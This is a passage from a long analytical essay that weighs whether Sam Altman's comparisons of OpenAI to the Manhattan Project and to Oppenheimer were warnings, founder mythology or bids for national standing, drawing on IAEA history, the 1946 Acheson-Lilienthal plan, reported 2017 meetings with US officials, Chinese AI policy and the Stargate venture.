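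Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall private companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, said she did not think the country needed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Altman could have taken the same position, which would have left OpenAI with fewer obligations. His support for an agency that could revoke OpenAI's licence is therefore evidence that the comparisons were warnings.

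Marcus also wanted an agency, but he warned that the companies it regulated might end up controlling it, and that rules only big companies could afford to follow might keep small ones out. Altman's proposal dealt with part of this problem. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects should have room to work. His proposal did less to keep the leading companies from writing the tests themselves, and Altman offered to send Kennedy recommendations for people to run the agency.

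### What the IAEA can and cannot do

Durbin doubted that nuclear examples helped. He said the government had been involved in nuclear research "from day one", at least in the United States, while he was now dealing with an innovation that had no natural boundary. Altman replied that there was a precedent: "We've done it before with the IAEA."

The IAEA is an international organisation based in Vienna and founded in 1957, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. It helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. Most of its inspection rights come from agreements that countries sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty let five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States,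 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them, and those countries promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, agreed to inspections and received a right to civil nuclear technology.

The inspections work like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material and the places that handle it, and each plant keeps accounts of what comes in, goes out and remains. IAEA inspectors check these accounts by counting fuel assemblies and weighing and sampling material. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. The agency has rough figures for how much missing material should cause alarm. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, about the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

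Inspectors who check a country's declarations can miss what the country leaves out. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work, and the IAEA then drew up a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The agency has no force of its own. When it finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the same five nuclear powers have vetoes. It cannot make those powers disarm, and it could not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

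The IAEA concentrates on countries that have promised not to build a weapon, while OpenAI's proposed authority would inspect developers who were openly building superintelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted rules for "any effort" above the threshold, which would include OpenAI's own. If governments instead copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty faithfully, a few leading companies would keep building superintelligence while inspectors made sure that nobody else did.

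They also wanted an authority with stronger powers than the IAEA. The IAEA does not license reactors, because national regulators do that, and its safety standards are mostly advice to governments. An authority that could restrict the release of a company's product would both inspect and license firms in every member country. The phrase "something like an IAEA" made a radical institution sound familiar.

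The inspectors' success would depend partly on whether they could track compute as the IAEA tracks uranium. Altman told Durbin that they could make a start, because training the best models takes advanced chips called GPUs, competitive GPUs are scarce, and the United States has power over the companies in the supply chain. The two are similar in that enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants and training a leading AI model takes large data centres that draw a lot of electricity, so inspectors know what to look for in both cases.

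The similarity between chips and uranium is weaker when it comes to inspection. A company can use the same chips to forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a dangerous model, so an inspector who finds the chips learns little about their use. Enrichment plants can also serve either power stations or bombs, but inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. They have no equally simple test for a model's abilities. The amount of compute that matters also keeps changing, as Altman conceded to Ossoff. Better bomb designs can reduce the uranium a weapon needs, but only to a physical minimum, and nobody has found a minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

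Copying is a bigger problem, because material accounting relies on stolen uranium being missing from the place it came from. A trained AI model is a computer file, and if a thief copies it, the original is still there. Running the model also takes far less computing power than training it, so inspectors who counted chips might notice a company training an undeclared model but would have much more trouble finding a stolen one.

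Despite these difficulties, Altman again suggested an organisation similar to the IAEA at the same New Delhi summit in 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). If he had only wanted to sound responsible in the spring of 2023, he would have had little reason to repeat the proposal almost three years later. Its chances of being adopted were shrinking, though. Brookings (2026) noted after the summit that Washington opposed formal structures for global AI governance, although it might support voluntary cooperation.

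### The plan of 1946

In 1946, more than a decade before the IAEA existed, Oppenheimer considered international inspection and didn't think it would be enough. In January of that year the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, with Groves as a member, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the government's Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them, and the other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey telephone company. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked almost continuously for seven weeks and finished on 16 March. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they had begun far apart and ended in complete agreement.

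The plan soon became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the two chairmen. The consultants concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security against atomic warfare" in a system where countries promised not to make bombs and inspection was the only control. Much of the work was nearly the same for peaceful and military uses, so a country could go far towards a bomb without breaking its promise. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they inspected, and they couldn't look for a method they had never heard of. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors.

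The consultants doubted that anyone good would want the job, since a talented scientist would rather make discoveries than spend years looking for signs of cheating. But they thought rivalry was the main problem. As long as countries could run dangerous plants of their own, each would suspect its neighbours and so be tempted to cheat.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's useful uranium and thorium or control them through leases, and leave as much of the other work as possible to countries and private companies. The consultants still considered inspection vital, but ownership would make it much easier. Inspectors would no longer have to work out why a country was running an enrichment plant, because no country would be allowed to run one.

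OpenAI's inspectorate is the kind of arrangement that Oppenheimer's group rejected. The companies would keep the dangerous work and the motive to race, and officials would try to keep up with engineers who knew more than they did. Blumenthal made much the same complaint at the hearing, telling the witnesses that their companies' scientists would "run circles around" any agency without its own expertise. The joint government project in the 2023 post comes closer to the 1946 plan, since it could take the most dangerous work away from competing firms, but the post covers it in only part of a sentence.

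The 1946 plan also failed, for political reasons. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch added a demand for swift punishment of violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. He presented what became known as the Baruch Plan in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before setting up a system of control.

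Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Acheson's committee had told Byrnes that the plan did not require the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, to stop making them at the outset. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a foreign agency while the Americans kept their arsenal. The United States, for its part, would have had to share information. The committee estimated that what other countries needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a determined rival's five-year programme by as much as a year.

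Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report* attributes the end of the plan to a Soviet veto, which leaves out some of the history. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto came in the Security Council in 1948, when the negotiations were already hopeless. It isn't clear that the consultants' original version would have done any better, since Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

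The history partly supports reading the comparisons as warnings, because it shows that people who wait until a race has begun may find it too late to agree on limits. But it also shows that when the country or company that is ahead calls for control, outsiders see it as asking everyone to accept limits while it keeps its lead.

### The argument from inevitability

The main objection to reading the comparisons as warnings is that the same leaders also gave a reason to keep building. "Governance of superintelligence" (2023) warned that superintelligence might be catastrophic, but also said it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating it. Together, these claims can excuse whoever builds it. If somebody is going to build it anyway, a careful builder does no extra harm and may do some good by arriving before a careless one. Altman had made this argument to Musk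 about Google in 2015. It can justify almost anything that a competitor might also do.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons for "building this technology at all". They expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth and help on problems that people could not solve alone. They also thought that stopping it was impractical, because the benefits were tremendous, the cost of building it fell every year, the number of builders was growing quickly, and it was part of the path that technology was already on. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might not work. They concluded that "we have to get it right".

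The Decoder summarised this as a claim that superintelligence is inevitable. The authors were a little more careful, since something can be risky and difficult to stop without being unstoppable. But their reply to the objection depends on the stronger claim. If determined governments could stop superintelligence, even with great difficulty and risk, then building it would be a choice, and the authors would have to argue that it was better than accepting the difficulty and risk of stopping it.

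OpenAI's leaders also contributed to the trends they described, so they couldn't treat them as outside their control. They cited the growing number of AI developers as a reason why nobody could stop, but OpenAI had done a great deal to attract those developers. In its report on the Senate hearing, CNN wrote that the success of ChatGPT had "renewed an arms race over AI".

Their proposals are also hard to reconcile with their pessimism about a pause. An international authority that tracked compute and energy, inspected every large project and limited yearly progress would already have many of the powers of a global surveillance regime. If it could limit the rate of progress, it could probably also stop progress for a while.

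The authors didn't spell out an answer to this, but there is a reasonable one. A speed limit on the leading companies only has to cover a few very large projects, and the companies might accept it because they could keep building and selling. A permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller projects as costs fell, and everyone it covered would have a strong reason to hide. So a speed limit could work where a ban would not. But falling costs would eventually undermine the speed limit too, and it would only buy time. The authors would then need to explain how they meant to use that time, and their best answer is the safety research in their third proposal.

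Hawley asked Altman whether he agreed with the six-month pause that the open letter of March 2023 had called for. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4 and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six. He preferred safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause", and asked what anyone would do when the six months ended. He expected that OpenAI would someday need to stop because it had found something it didn't understand, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

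Other people in the room were at least as sure that nobody would stop. Blumenthal said that the rest of the world wouldn't wait, and Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause wasn't realistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems. So the belief was not just an excuse OpenAI had invented. It can still be self-fulfilling, because every company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too.

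Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants started from a similar belief in 1946. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they wrote that the American monopoly on the bomb would "inevitably disappear", and that their plan would probably make it disappear sooner. They recommended that the United States, along with every other country, give up the most dangerous work to an agency that no single country owned, rather than build faster because others would build anyway. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders could have drawn the same conclusion from their own premise. They suggested something similar, a joint government project, but they offered it as one of "many ways" to coordinate and didn't promise that OpenAI would join.

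## The case that the comparisons were founder mythology

Altman's remark that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday makes more sense as part of a story about Altman than as a warning, because his birthday has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

A young company has little to show, so its founder has to ask people to join it, fund it or write about it based on what it might become. Comparing it to the Manhattan Project suggests that a small group of gifted people is about to change history, and that the person who brought them together will be remembered for it. Altman understood how such stories work. According to New York Magazine, he wrote on his blog that the most successful founders "are on a mission to create something closer to a religion", and that forming a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. He was describing founders in general, but he clearly thought that a sense of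 mission mattered more to them than a business plan.

This reading can also explain the warnings. If AI might destroy the world, whoever builds it safely will have saved the world, so each warning makes the builder seem more important. The technology writer Jathan Sadowski told the magazine that Altman saw himself as a kind of superman who "will at once create the thing that destroys us and save us from it". People remember Oppenheimer for his burden as well as his achievement, which makes him a better model for this role than an ordinary inventor such as Thomas Edison.

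### The shared birthday

If births were spread evenly over a 365-day year, the chance that a given person shares Oppenheimer's birthday would be 1 in 365, or about 0.27 per cent. The coincidence is less striking than it sounds, because it could have happened to many people.

The chance that one person does not share the birthday is 364/365, so the chance that nobody in a group of n people shares it is (364/365)^n. For 253 people the chance that at least one of them does is

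1 − (364/365)^253 ≈ 0.5005,

or just over a half. Far more than 253 people have founded ambitious technology companies. According to New York Magazine, Y Combinator heard pitches in person from about 1,000 start-ups a year when Altman was its president. If each had sent one founder, we would expect two or three of them every year to have been born on 22 April.

Even this makes the coincidence look rarer than it is, because a founder could have cited a shared birthday with another scientist, such as Einstein, who was born on 14 March. If ten famous figures with different birthdays would have done equally well, each founder has a 10 in 365 chance of a match, and there is about an even chance that at least one founder in a group of 25 has one.

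Altman shares a birthday with Oppenheimer. That coincidence shows nothing about him, but he chose to mention it to a reporter. This does show that he had noticed a parallel between himself and Oppenheimer and wanted other people to notice it too. I wouldn't put much weight on it, since people enjoy sharing a birthday with anyone famous and he may have been joking.

Others have found significance in Altman's birthday without referring to Oppenheimer. In Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), a transcript of a talk at the university, the host introduced Altman by listing his honours, including Time's CEO of the year for 2023. The host then said that Altman's birthday had been on Monday and called this "an auspicious moment".

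### What Altman took from Oppenheimer's speech

The line Altman gave Metz, "Technology happens because it is possible", comes from a better original, a speech Oppenheimer gave to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director. Most of his listeners had worked on the bomb, and he wanted to talk about what they had done.

In *Farewell, Los Alamos*, Oppenheimer (1945) listed the reasons people had given for joining the project. At first they had feared that the enemy would get the bomb before they did. Some were curious, and some wanted adventure. Others thought that the world should know what was possible, or that the work was least likely to end in disaster if the United States did it. He said he believed all of these reasons and had probably given them all himself. But "when you come right down to it", they had done the job because it was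 "an organic necessity". He added, "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

Altman kept this part of the speech, and someone who read only this passage would think his paraphrase was fair. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reads the passage similarly, noting in its introduction to *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* that Oppenheimer did not apologise for the bomb and instead justified pursuing it as inevitable.

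However, Oppenheimer was talking about scientists, who he thought could not stop because of what they believed. They thought it was good to find out how the world works and to give mankind "the greatest possible power to control the world". To stop, they would have had to give up the beliefs that made them scientists. Altman left people out and said only that technology happens if it is possible.

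If a technology happens because certain people acted on their beliefs, rather than by itself, they have more to answer for, and we can ask whether they were right to act. Oppenheimer accepted this. In the same passage he said that scientists must believe in spreading knowledge and be "willing to take the consequences".

He spent much of the speech on those consequences. He criticised people who tried to "wiggle out" by saying that atomic energy mattered mainly for its peaceful uses, or that the bomb was only one more weapon in a long series. He thought such arguments made a "very grave crisis" more dangerous. As a start, he suggested an interim agreement under which a joint commission would develop the peaceful uses of atomic energy, countries would exchange scientists and students, and nobody would make bombs. He was troubled that the US government talked as if the weapons were its responsibility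 alone, when Americans were 140 million people in a world of two billion. Near the end he told his colleagues that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too".

Altman's version is also doubtful as a general rule. Supersonic passenger flight is possible, since Concorde carried paying passengers for 27 years, but no airline has offered it since 2003. Altman knows this market because he has invested in developing a supersonic aeroplane. Besides being possible, a technology needs people who want it and somebody to pay for it, and Altman knew that, having just signed a billion-dollar contract.

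The omission doesn't show that Altman was indifferent to responsibility. We shouldn't expect a man to summarise a whole speech over dinner, and he wrote about responsibility at length four years later in the governance post. But the omission does count against reading his remarks that evening as a warning. Someone who wanted to use Oppenheimer to alarm a reporter could have quoted what the speech said about a grave crisis, whereas Altman chose the sentence that came closest to an excuse.

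Oppenheimer also told the scientists that they had "certain interests in playing up the bomb", because they had made it and "our pride is involved". A little later he urged them to separate what they knew to be true from what they hoped might be true. Altman's boast about the Manhattan Project, with its "level of ambition we aspire to", is somewhere between knowledge and hope. Mark Jacobstein, who worked with Altman at his first company, Loopt, thought he had a habit of this. He told Keach Hagey for her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), that there was "a blurring" between what Altman thought he might accomplish and what he had already accomplished.

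### Recruits and investors

The Manhattan Project was a natural model for hiring. In 2015, as in 1942, few people had the skills the work required, and most of them already had good jobs. Google could pay them far more than a nonprofit could, so OpenAI had to offer something Google did not. Some early recruits took large pay cuts to join, and Sutskever has recalled that the pitch was that they would save the world.

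Altman described how OpenAI recruited in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years*. "The pitch was just come build AGI," he said. He thought it worked because the goal was then "heretical", which put off 99 per cent of people and left "the really talented, original thinkers". A company building the ten-thousandth photo-sharing app, he said, would struggle to hire anyone good.

I think he was half right. A small laboratory with an ordinary goal would have had to compete with Google on salary, and it would have lost. But an outrageous goal selects for a taste for outrageous goals as well as talent, and it puts off careful people, many of whom are very good. A staff chosen this way will probably believe the founder's story more readily than outsiders do, which is useful to the founder but may be bad for the company's judgment.

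Altman's answer to Bloomberg shows that a grand aim attracted researchers, but not that the comparison with the Manhattan Project did, since he talked about AGI and didn't mention the project. Perhaps nobody joined OpenAI because of the comparison. The best evidence that he used it to win support is still the 2015 email, which he sent to a possible donor, not a recruit.

After the conversation that email began, Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025), which reprints an interview from the Financial Times. He might have funded the plan under a less dramatic name, though. The dinner with Metz is weaker evidence. Microsoft had already agreed to invest its billion dollars by then, so Altman wasn't trying to win that money with the remark.

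### Who made the image

Journalists turned these scattered remarks into a portrait of Altman as a modern Oppenheimer. In September 2023, two months after Nolan's film opened, New York Magazine headlined its profile of him "Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age", a stronger claim than any in his documented remarks.

The headline was also unflattering. The profile's writer asked how far people should trust a man with so much power, and described "the imperialist cloaked in nice". The magazine treated Altman's comparison, which he had offered as a measure of ambition, as a reason to worry about him.

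The praise in the profile came mostly from Altman's friends. Jack Kornfield, a Buddhist teacher who had meditated with him, told an audience in San Francisco that Altman had "a pure heart". The fashion designer Diane von Furstenberg said that meeting him was "a little bit like meeting Einstein".

ChatGPT, not the comparison to Oppenheimer, made Altman famous. In June 2023, before the film *Oppenheimer* came out, *The unstoppable craze of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) described excitement about him and his company as a common theme at a technology conference that week. The comparison gave journalists a way to describe a man readers already wanted to know about, and some turned to older heroes. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, a review of two books about OpenAI, opens with Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and was punished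 for it. Bird and Sherwin had put the same figure in the title of their biography of Oppenheimer.

Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI for years, treats this grandeur as a means of control. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she describes two camps in the industry, one that fears AI will cause a catastrophe and wants to slow it down, and another that wants to build it as fast as possible. Hao argues that both were "preaching from the same bible", since they treated AGI as nearly certain to arrive and each claimed the "moral authority to keep AI development within the control of its adherents". On this account, a leader can switch between predicting catastrophe and promising abundance, and use either to argue that people like him should be in charge.

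Hao's argument describes what the two camps have in common better than it explains their motives, because people who sincerely expected AGI would also talk about it constantly and want to influence how it was built. Altman's critics have also contributed to the legend by readily using religious language about him, as in Hao's chapter titles "Divine Right" and "The Two Prophets".

*The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* (Cooperman, 2025) retells Hao's story of Altman saying on stage that the best book he had read in the previous year was *The Mind of Napoleon*. "Obviously deeply flawed human, but man, impressive," he said, and he admired how Napoleon had reinterpreted the motto of the French Revolution in ways that strengthened his own power. Altman's interest in Napoleon doesn't show that he wanted similar power, but it suggests he might not be put off by the sad half of Oppenheimer's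 life.

### Is it marketing?

Some critics think these comparisons, frightening or inspiring, are simply advertising, since comparing a product to the atomic bomb also tells customers how powerful it is. Altman has described himself as OpenAI's "marketing division", according to The Irish Times. But he made his first two comparisons before OpenAI had a commercial product to advertise. Such talk also had a drawback in those years, because many researchers thought people who promised AGI were foolish. And if Altman really believed that AI would be as important as the bomb, he would have said much the same things, and they would have promoted his company just as well. Their marketing value explains why he had no reason to stop making such comparisons after ChatGPT came out, but it doesn't show whether he believed them.

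### Altman's doubts about himself

Altman has often described himself in ways that don't fit a founder myth. In 2016 he said that if he weren't involved in AI, he would wonder why the people who were got to decide what happened to him. In March 2023 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that somebody else might enjoy his job more, or be much more charismatic. He told New York Magazine that he was running "one of a handful", then corrected this to the "top few dozen of the most important technology projects". He has admitted that he is "pretty disconnected from the reality of life for most people". He told the Financial Times that his childhood showed no signs of future stardom, and called himself "a kind of nerdy Jewish kid in the Midwest". He also objected to Hagey's plan for a biography, saying that such books focus too much on individuals.

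Those who see the comparisons as mythology can reply that the reluctant hero from an unlikely place is one of the oldest kinds of hero, and that Oppenheimer's own legend depends on his doubts. Altman's modesty also has limits, since he has claimed "an absolutely delusional level of self-confidence".

If both boasting and modesty show that Altman was building a myth, then nothing he could say would count against the theory. Testing it requires cases where the theory and its rivals predict different things. One such case is his choice of comparison when a grander one was available. A founder building a legend should prefer histories with a hero.

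Altman's comparisons did not always suggest a role like Oppenheimer's for him. He told the Senate that AI could be a "printing press moment", and he offered Von the transistor, whose inventors most people can't name, as an alternative to the bomb. He also compared AI to two periods that nobody directed. In the Financial Times interview in May 2025, he said that he used to think AI was as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, and that the Renaissance now seemed a better comparison because of the "explosion in creativity".

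Yet in the same interview Altman said that he had the "coolest, most important job maybe in history", and the interviewer thought he sounded "like a man convinced of his own destiny". He made a similar claim after the board fired and reinstated him, telling Fridman in *Transcript for Sam Altman* that he had always expected "something crazy and explosive" to happen between OpenAI's founding and the creation of AGI. "The road to AGI should be a giant power struggle," he said, before correcting himself to say that he only expected one. He described his firing as a stage on the way to AGI, whereas most executives would treat it as a personal setback or a failure of the company.

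In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer suggested that the history of OpenAI looked like the story of "an incredibly ambitious young man" and asked Altman for his personal motive. Altman began with his long-standing belief in AGI, and he may well have been sincere. If a founder believes that AGI will be the most important invention in history and that he is helping to build it, a myth about himself follows from those beliefs without his having to invent one.

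## The case that the comparisons were claims to national standing

Comparing a company with the Manhattan Project makes the company look important, as a founder myth does for a person, because the project belonged to a state at war and had privileges that no private business could expect. Groves secured the highest priority rating for scarce materials, which put his orders ahead of almost everyone else's. When he couldn't get enough copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, the Treasury lent him more than 14,000 tons of silver. Congress paid for the project, although very few of its members knew what the money was for.

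Someone who persuades a government that his laboratory is the new Manhattan Project can hope for similar treatment without asking for each privilege. The comparison implies that his work matters as much as a war effort, that it deserves public money and that ordinary rules shouldn't hold it up. It also implies an enemy, because Roosevelt's government began its uranium work out of fear of a German bomb.

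This idea is easier to test than the idea that Altman was building a legend about himself. If he wanted national standing for OpenAI, we would expect him to have made the comparison when talking to officials, named a foreign rival and asked for money. By one detailed account, he did all of this in 2017.

### The meetings of 2017

In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Altman met US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 and told them China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government funding to keep pace. When someone pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation.

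He repeated the claim at several meetings. He promised one official proof but never sent any. The official looked into the supposed project and concluded that there was no evidence it existed. "It was just being used as a sales pitch," the official told the magazine. Altman says he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way.

He disputes the wording but not the meetings, the warning about China or the request for money. The phrase is also believable, because Altman had written to Musk about "a Manhattan Project for AI" two years before. On the other hand, the most damaging part of the story comes from one unnamed official, speaking almost nine years later. That official was unimpressed by a company that later became very valuable, and so has some reason to remember the pitch as a bad one.

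OpenAI was short of money at the time. Its founders were discussing whether to turn the nonprofit into a company, and by September Musk was demanding majority control of that company. Billions in federal funding would have let Altman and the others pay for their research without giving Musk what he wanted. They considered stranger sources of money too, including a scheme to have rival governments bid against one another, though Brockman says he never seriously entertained it.

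Farrow and Marantz describe meetings at which Altman asked for money and officials wanted evidence, but they do not describe a formal application that anyone turned down. It would therefore go too far to say that Washington refused to fund OpenAI. The billion dollars came from Microsoft two years later.

### What China was doing

The Chinese government did announce an ambitious AI plan that summer, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wants China to build a "first-mover advantage" and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It proposes using the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", which sounds a little like Groves. Its research goals include combinations of human and machine intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human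 intelligence levels".

Most of the State Council's goals belong to an industrial policy, though an American who heard about them second hand could easily have been alarmed. The council wanted the core AI industry to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030, and it wanted AI in factories, hospitals and courts. One of its basic principles was that the market should lead and companies should choose their own technical routes, a choice Groves did not leave to the market in the Manhattan Project. The council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and was behind in high-end chips.

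Farrow and Marantz say only that Altman first met the officials in the summer. He may have been exaggerating a real policy if they met after the plan was published on 20 July, but he can't have been relying on the published text if they met earlier. Once the plan was public, he could easily have sent it to the official who had asked for evidence, but the official received nothing.

A public plan does not rule out a secret project. The best attempt to measure what Chinese scientists were working on came in 2023 from CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. Its analysts searched Chinese and English databases for papers from 2018 to 2022 on abilities they considered steps towards AGI, such as reasoning, memory and learning from a few examples. They set aside thousands of papers on routine subjects such as self-driving cars and drones, and kept 850.

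Those papers came from researchers at 370 Chinese institutions, and five organisations in Beijing accounted for 70 per cent of them. CSET concluded that China's effort to build general AI was "genuine" and that other countries should take it seriously. It also read the 2017 plan as an announcement that China intended to build such systems. These findings are the best support for Altman's warning, since they show that many able Chinese researchers wanted to build general AI, as he did.

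It still falls well short of a Manhattan Project. The average institution in the study had about four papers. China set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to work on AGI in 2020, three years after Altman said the project was under way. The analysts acknowledged that they had chosen the papers by expert judgment, which outsiders can't reproduce, and that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were not a specific focus of the study. They also gave no comparable count for other countries, and a similar search of American universities would presumably have found many such papers.

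CSET's most important caveat is that countries tend not to publish strategic research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this suggested they were working on a bomb. A secret Chinese programme might have left a similar gap in the journals. So although hundreds of openly published papers are good evidence of ambition, they are rather poor evidence of a secret crash programme.

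ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a sceptic and a believer about whether China is racing to AGI. The sceptic says that Beijing's much-advertised "AI megaproject" cost only about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects rather than spent on one giant computing cluster. The believer points out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of AGI in spring 2023. That was after ChatGPT's release and almost six years after Altman's warning.

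By 2025 the argument had shifted to what China was doing at the time. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* called the story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading", because China's strategy prioritized long-term development while Silicon Valley pursued superintelligence. In 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly contrasted an American obsession with AGI with a more varied Chinese effort.

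Others thought this view much too relaxed. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, described a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. It quoted Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as saying that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In a later response to American commentators, CSET agreed that US companies were concentrating too narrowly on AGI, but said that China had "by no means de-emphasized" it. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reported that China's leading state-funded institutes were exploring other routes to AGI besides large models.

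The dispute is partly about what counts as racing. China can want AGI, pay for research on it and still put more effort into using the AI it already has. Wu's remark is also weak evidence of the party's intentions, just as Altman's ambitions are weak evidence of the White House's. But even if the Jamestown Foundation is right about 2025, nothing in these studies supports Altman's 2017 claim to officials that the project had already begun.

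CSET warned that countries that can't see each other's research may act on false assumptions and set off a cycle of countermeasures. Its example was the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. If the officials had believed Altman and paid for an American AGI project, China would have had a good reason to start the project he described.

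### Expecting the state to take over

According to Farrow and Marantz, OpenAI was to be privately funded "at least at first", but its founders imagined that the US government might have to take control if the implications for national security grew dire enough, perhaps by nationalising the laboratory and moving it to a secure bunker in the desert. The bunker sounds very much like Los Alamos, but Farrow and Marantz do not quote a document for this scenario, so it is hard to tell how seriously anyone meant it.

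The expectation of a government takeover fits poorly with the idea that Altman wanted state privileges for a private firm, because an owner who wants favours doesn't normally look forward to losing the business. A sincere belief that AGI would be too dangerous to leave in private hands explains it better. But the expectation was also flattering, since governments rarely seize something they can do without, and it committed the founders to nothing. Altman's plan of June 2015 had five private citizens deciding what was good for the world, and he did not say when they would hand that decision over.

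Altman returned to the subject in late August 2023, when he told New York Magazine that he was sympathetic to the point that a venture like his is "supposed to be a government project". The magazine presented this as a softer version of his 2016 remark about people in AI getting to decide what happened to everyone else. Fortune (2023) took it as another call for regulation, like the one he had made to the Senate.

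The magazine's reading is better. Altman was talking about who ought to have built the project, whereas regulation would leave it in private hands. He was sympathising with people who objected to his position, and he did not ask for money or offer to give anything up. Still, by saying that a government would normally do this work, he put OpenAI in the same class as the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings. A listener could conclude that OpenAI was doing a public duty the state had neglected.

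Farrow and Marantz reported that during the Biden administration, Altman looked into getting a security clearance so that he could join classified discussions of AI policy. He withdrew after staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation helping to coordinate the process, worried about the money he was trying to raise from foreign governments. Oppenheimer had needed the clearance he lost to do his job, but Altman built OpenAI without one, which shows how far the company was from being a government project.

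### Stargate and the letters of 2025

Altman got much closer to the government in January 2025. On 21 January, the day after President Trump's inauguration, he joined Trump, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a joint venture to build AI data centres across the United States. Altman called it the most important project of this era and told Trump that the companies could not have done it without him.

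Stargate looked like a national programme. The companies said it would protect the national security of America and its allies, and Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help them build. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher but not one of the company's leaders, compared costs the same day, writing that Stargate was on the scale of the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as a share of the economy.

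But the companies announced private investment, not a federal programme. The initial investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a technology fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The US government was not among them. Farrow and Marantz trace the venture to ChipCo, an earlier plan of Altman's for Gulf states to spend tens of billions of dollars on chip factories and data centres, some of them in the Middle East. The Biden administration withheld its approval. By their account, Altman and Trump spoke for 25 minutes a few days before the inauguration about announcing a version of the plan, timed so that Trump could take the credit.

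In May 2025 Altman set out a plan to extend Stargate to Abu Dhabi. A national project can have foreign partners, as Groves had British and Canadian ones. But Groves did not put plants in countries whose loyalty worried his security officers, and American security officials were anxious about placing advanced computing in the Gulf. If national security was the reason to support OpenAI, the company had to explain why some of its computing capacity should be in a foreign monarchy. It could answer that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China.

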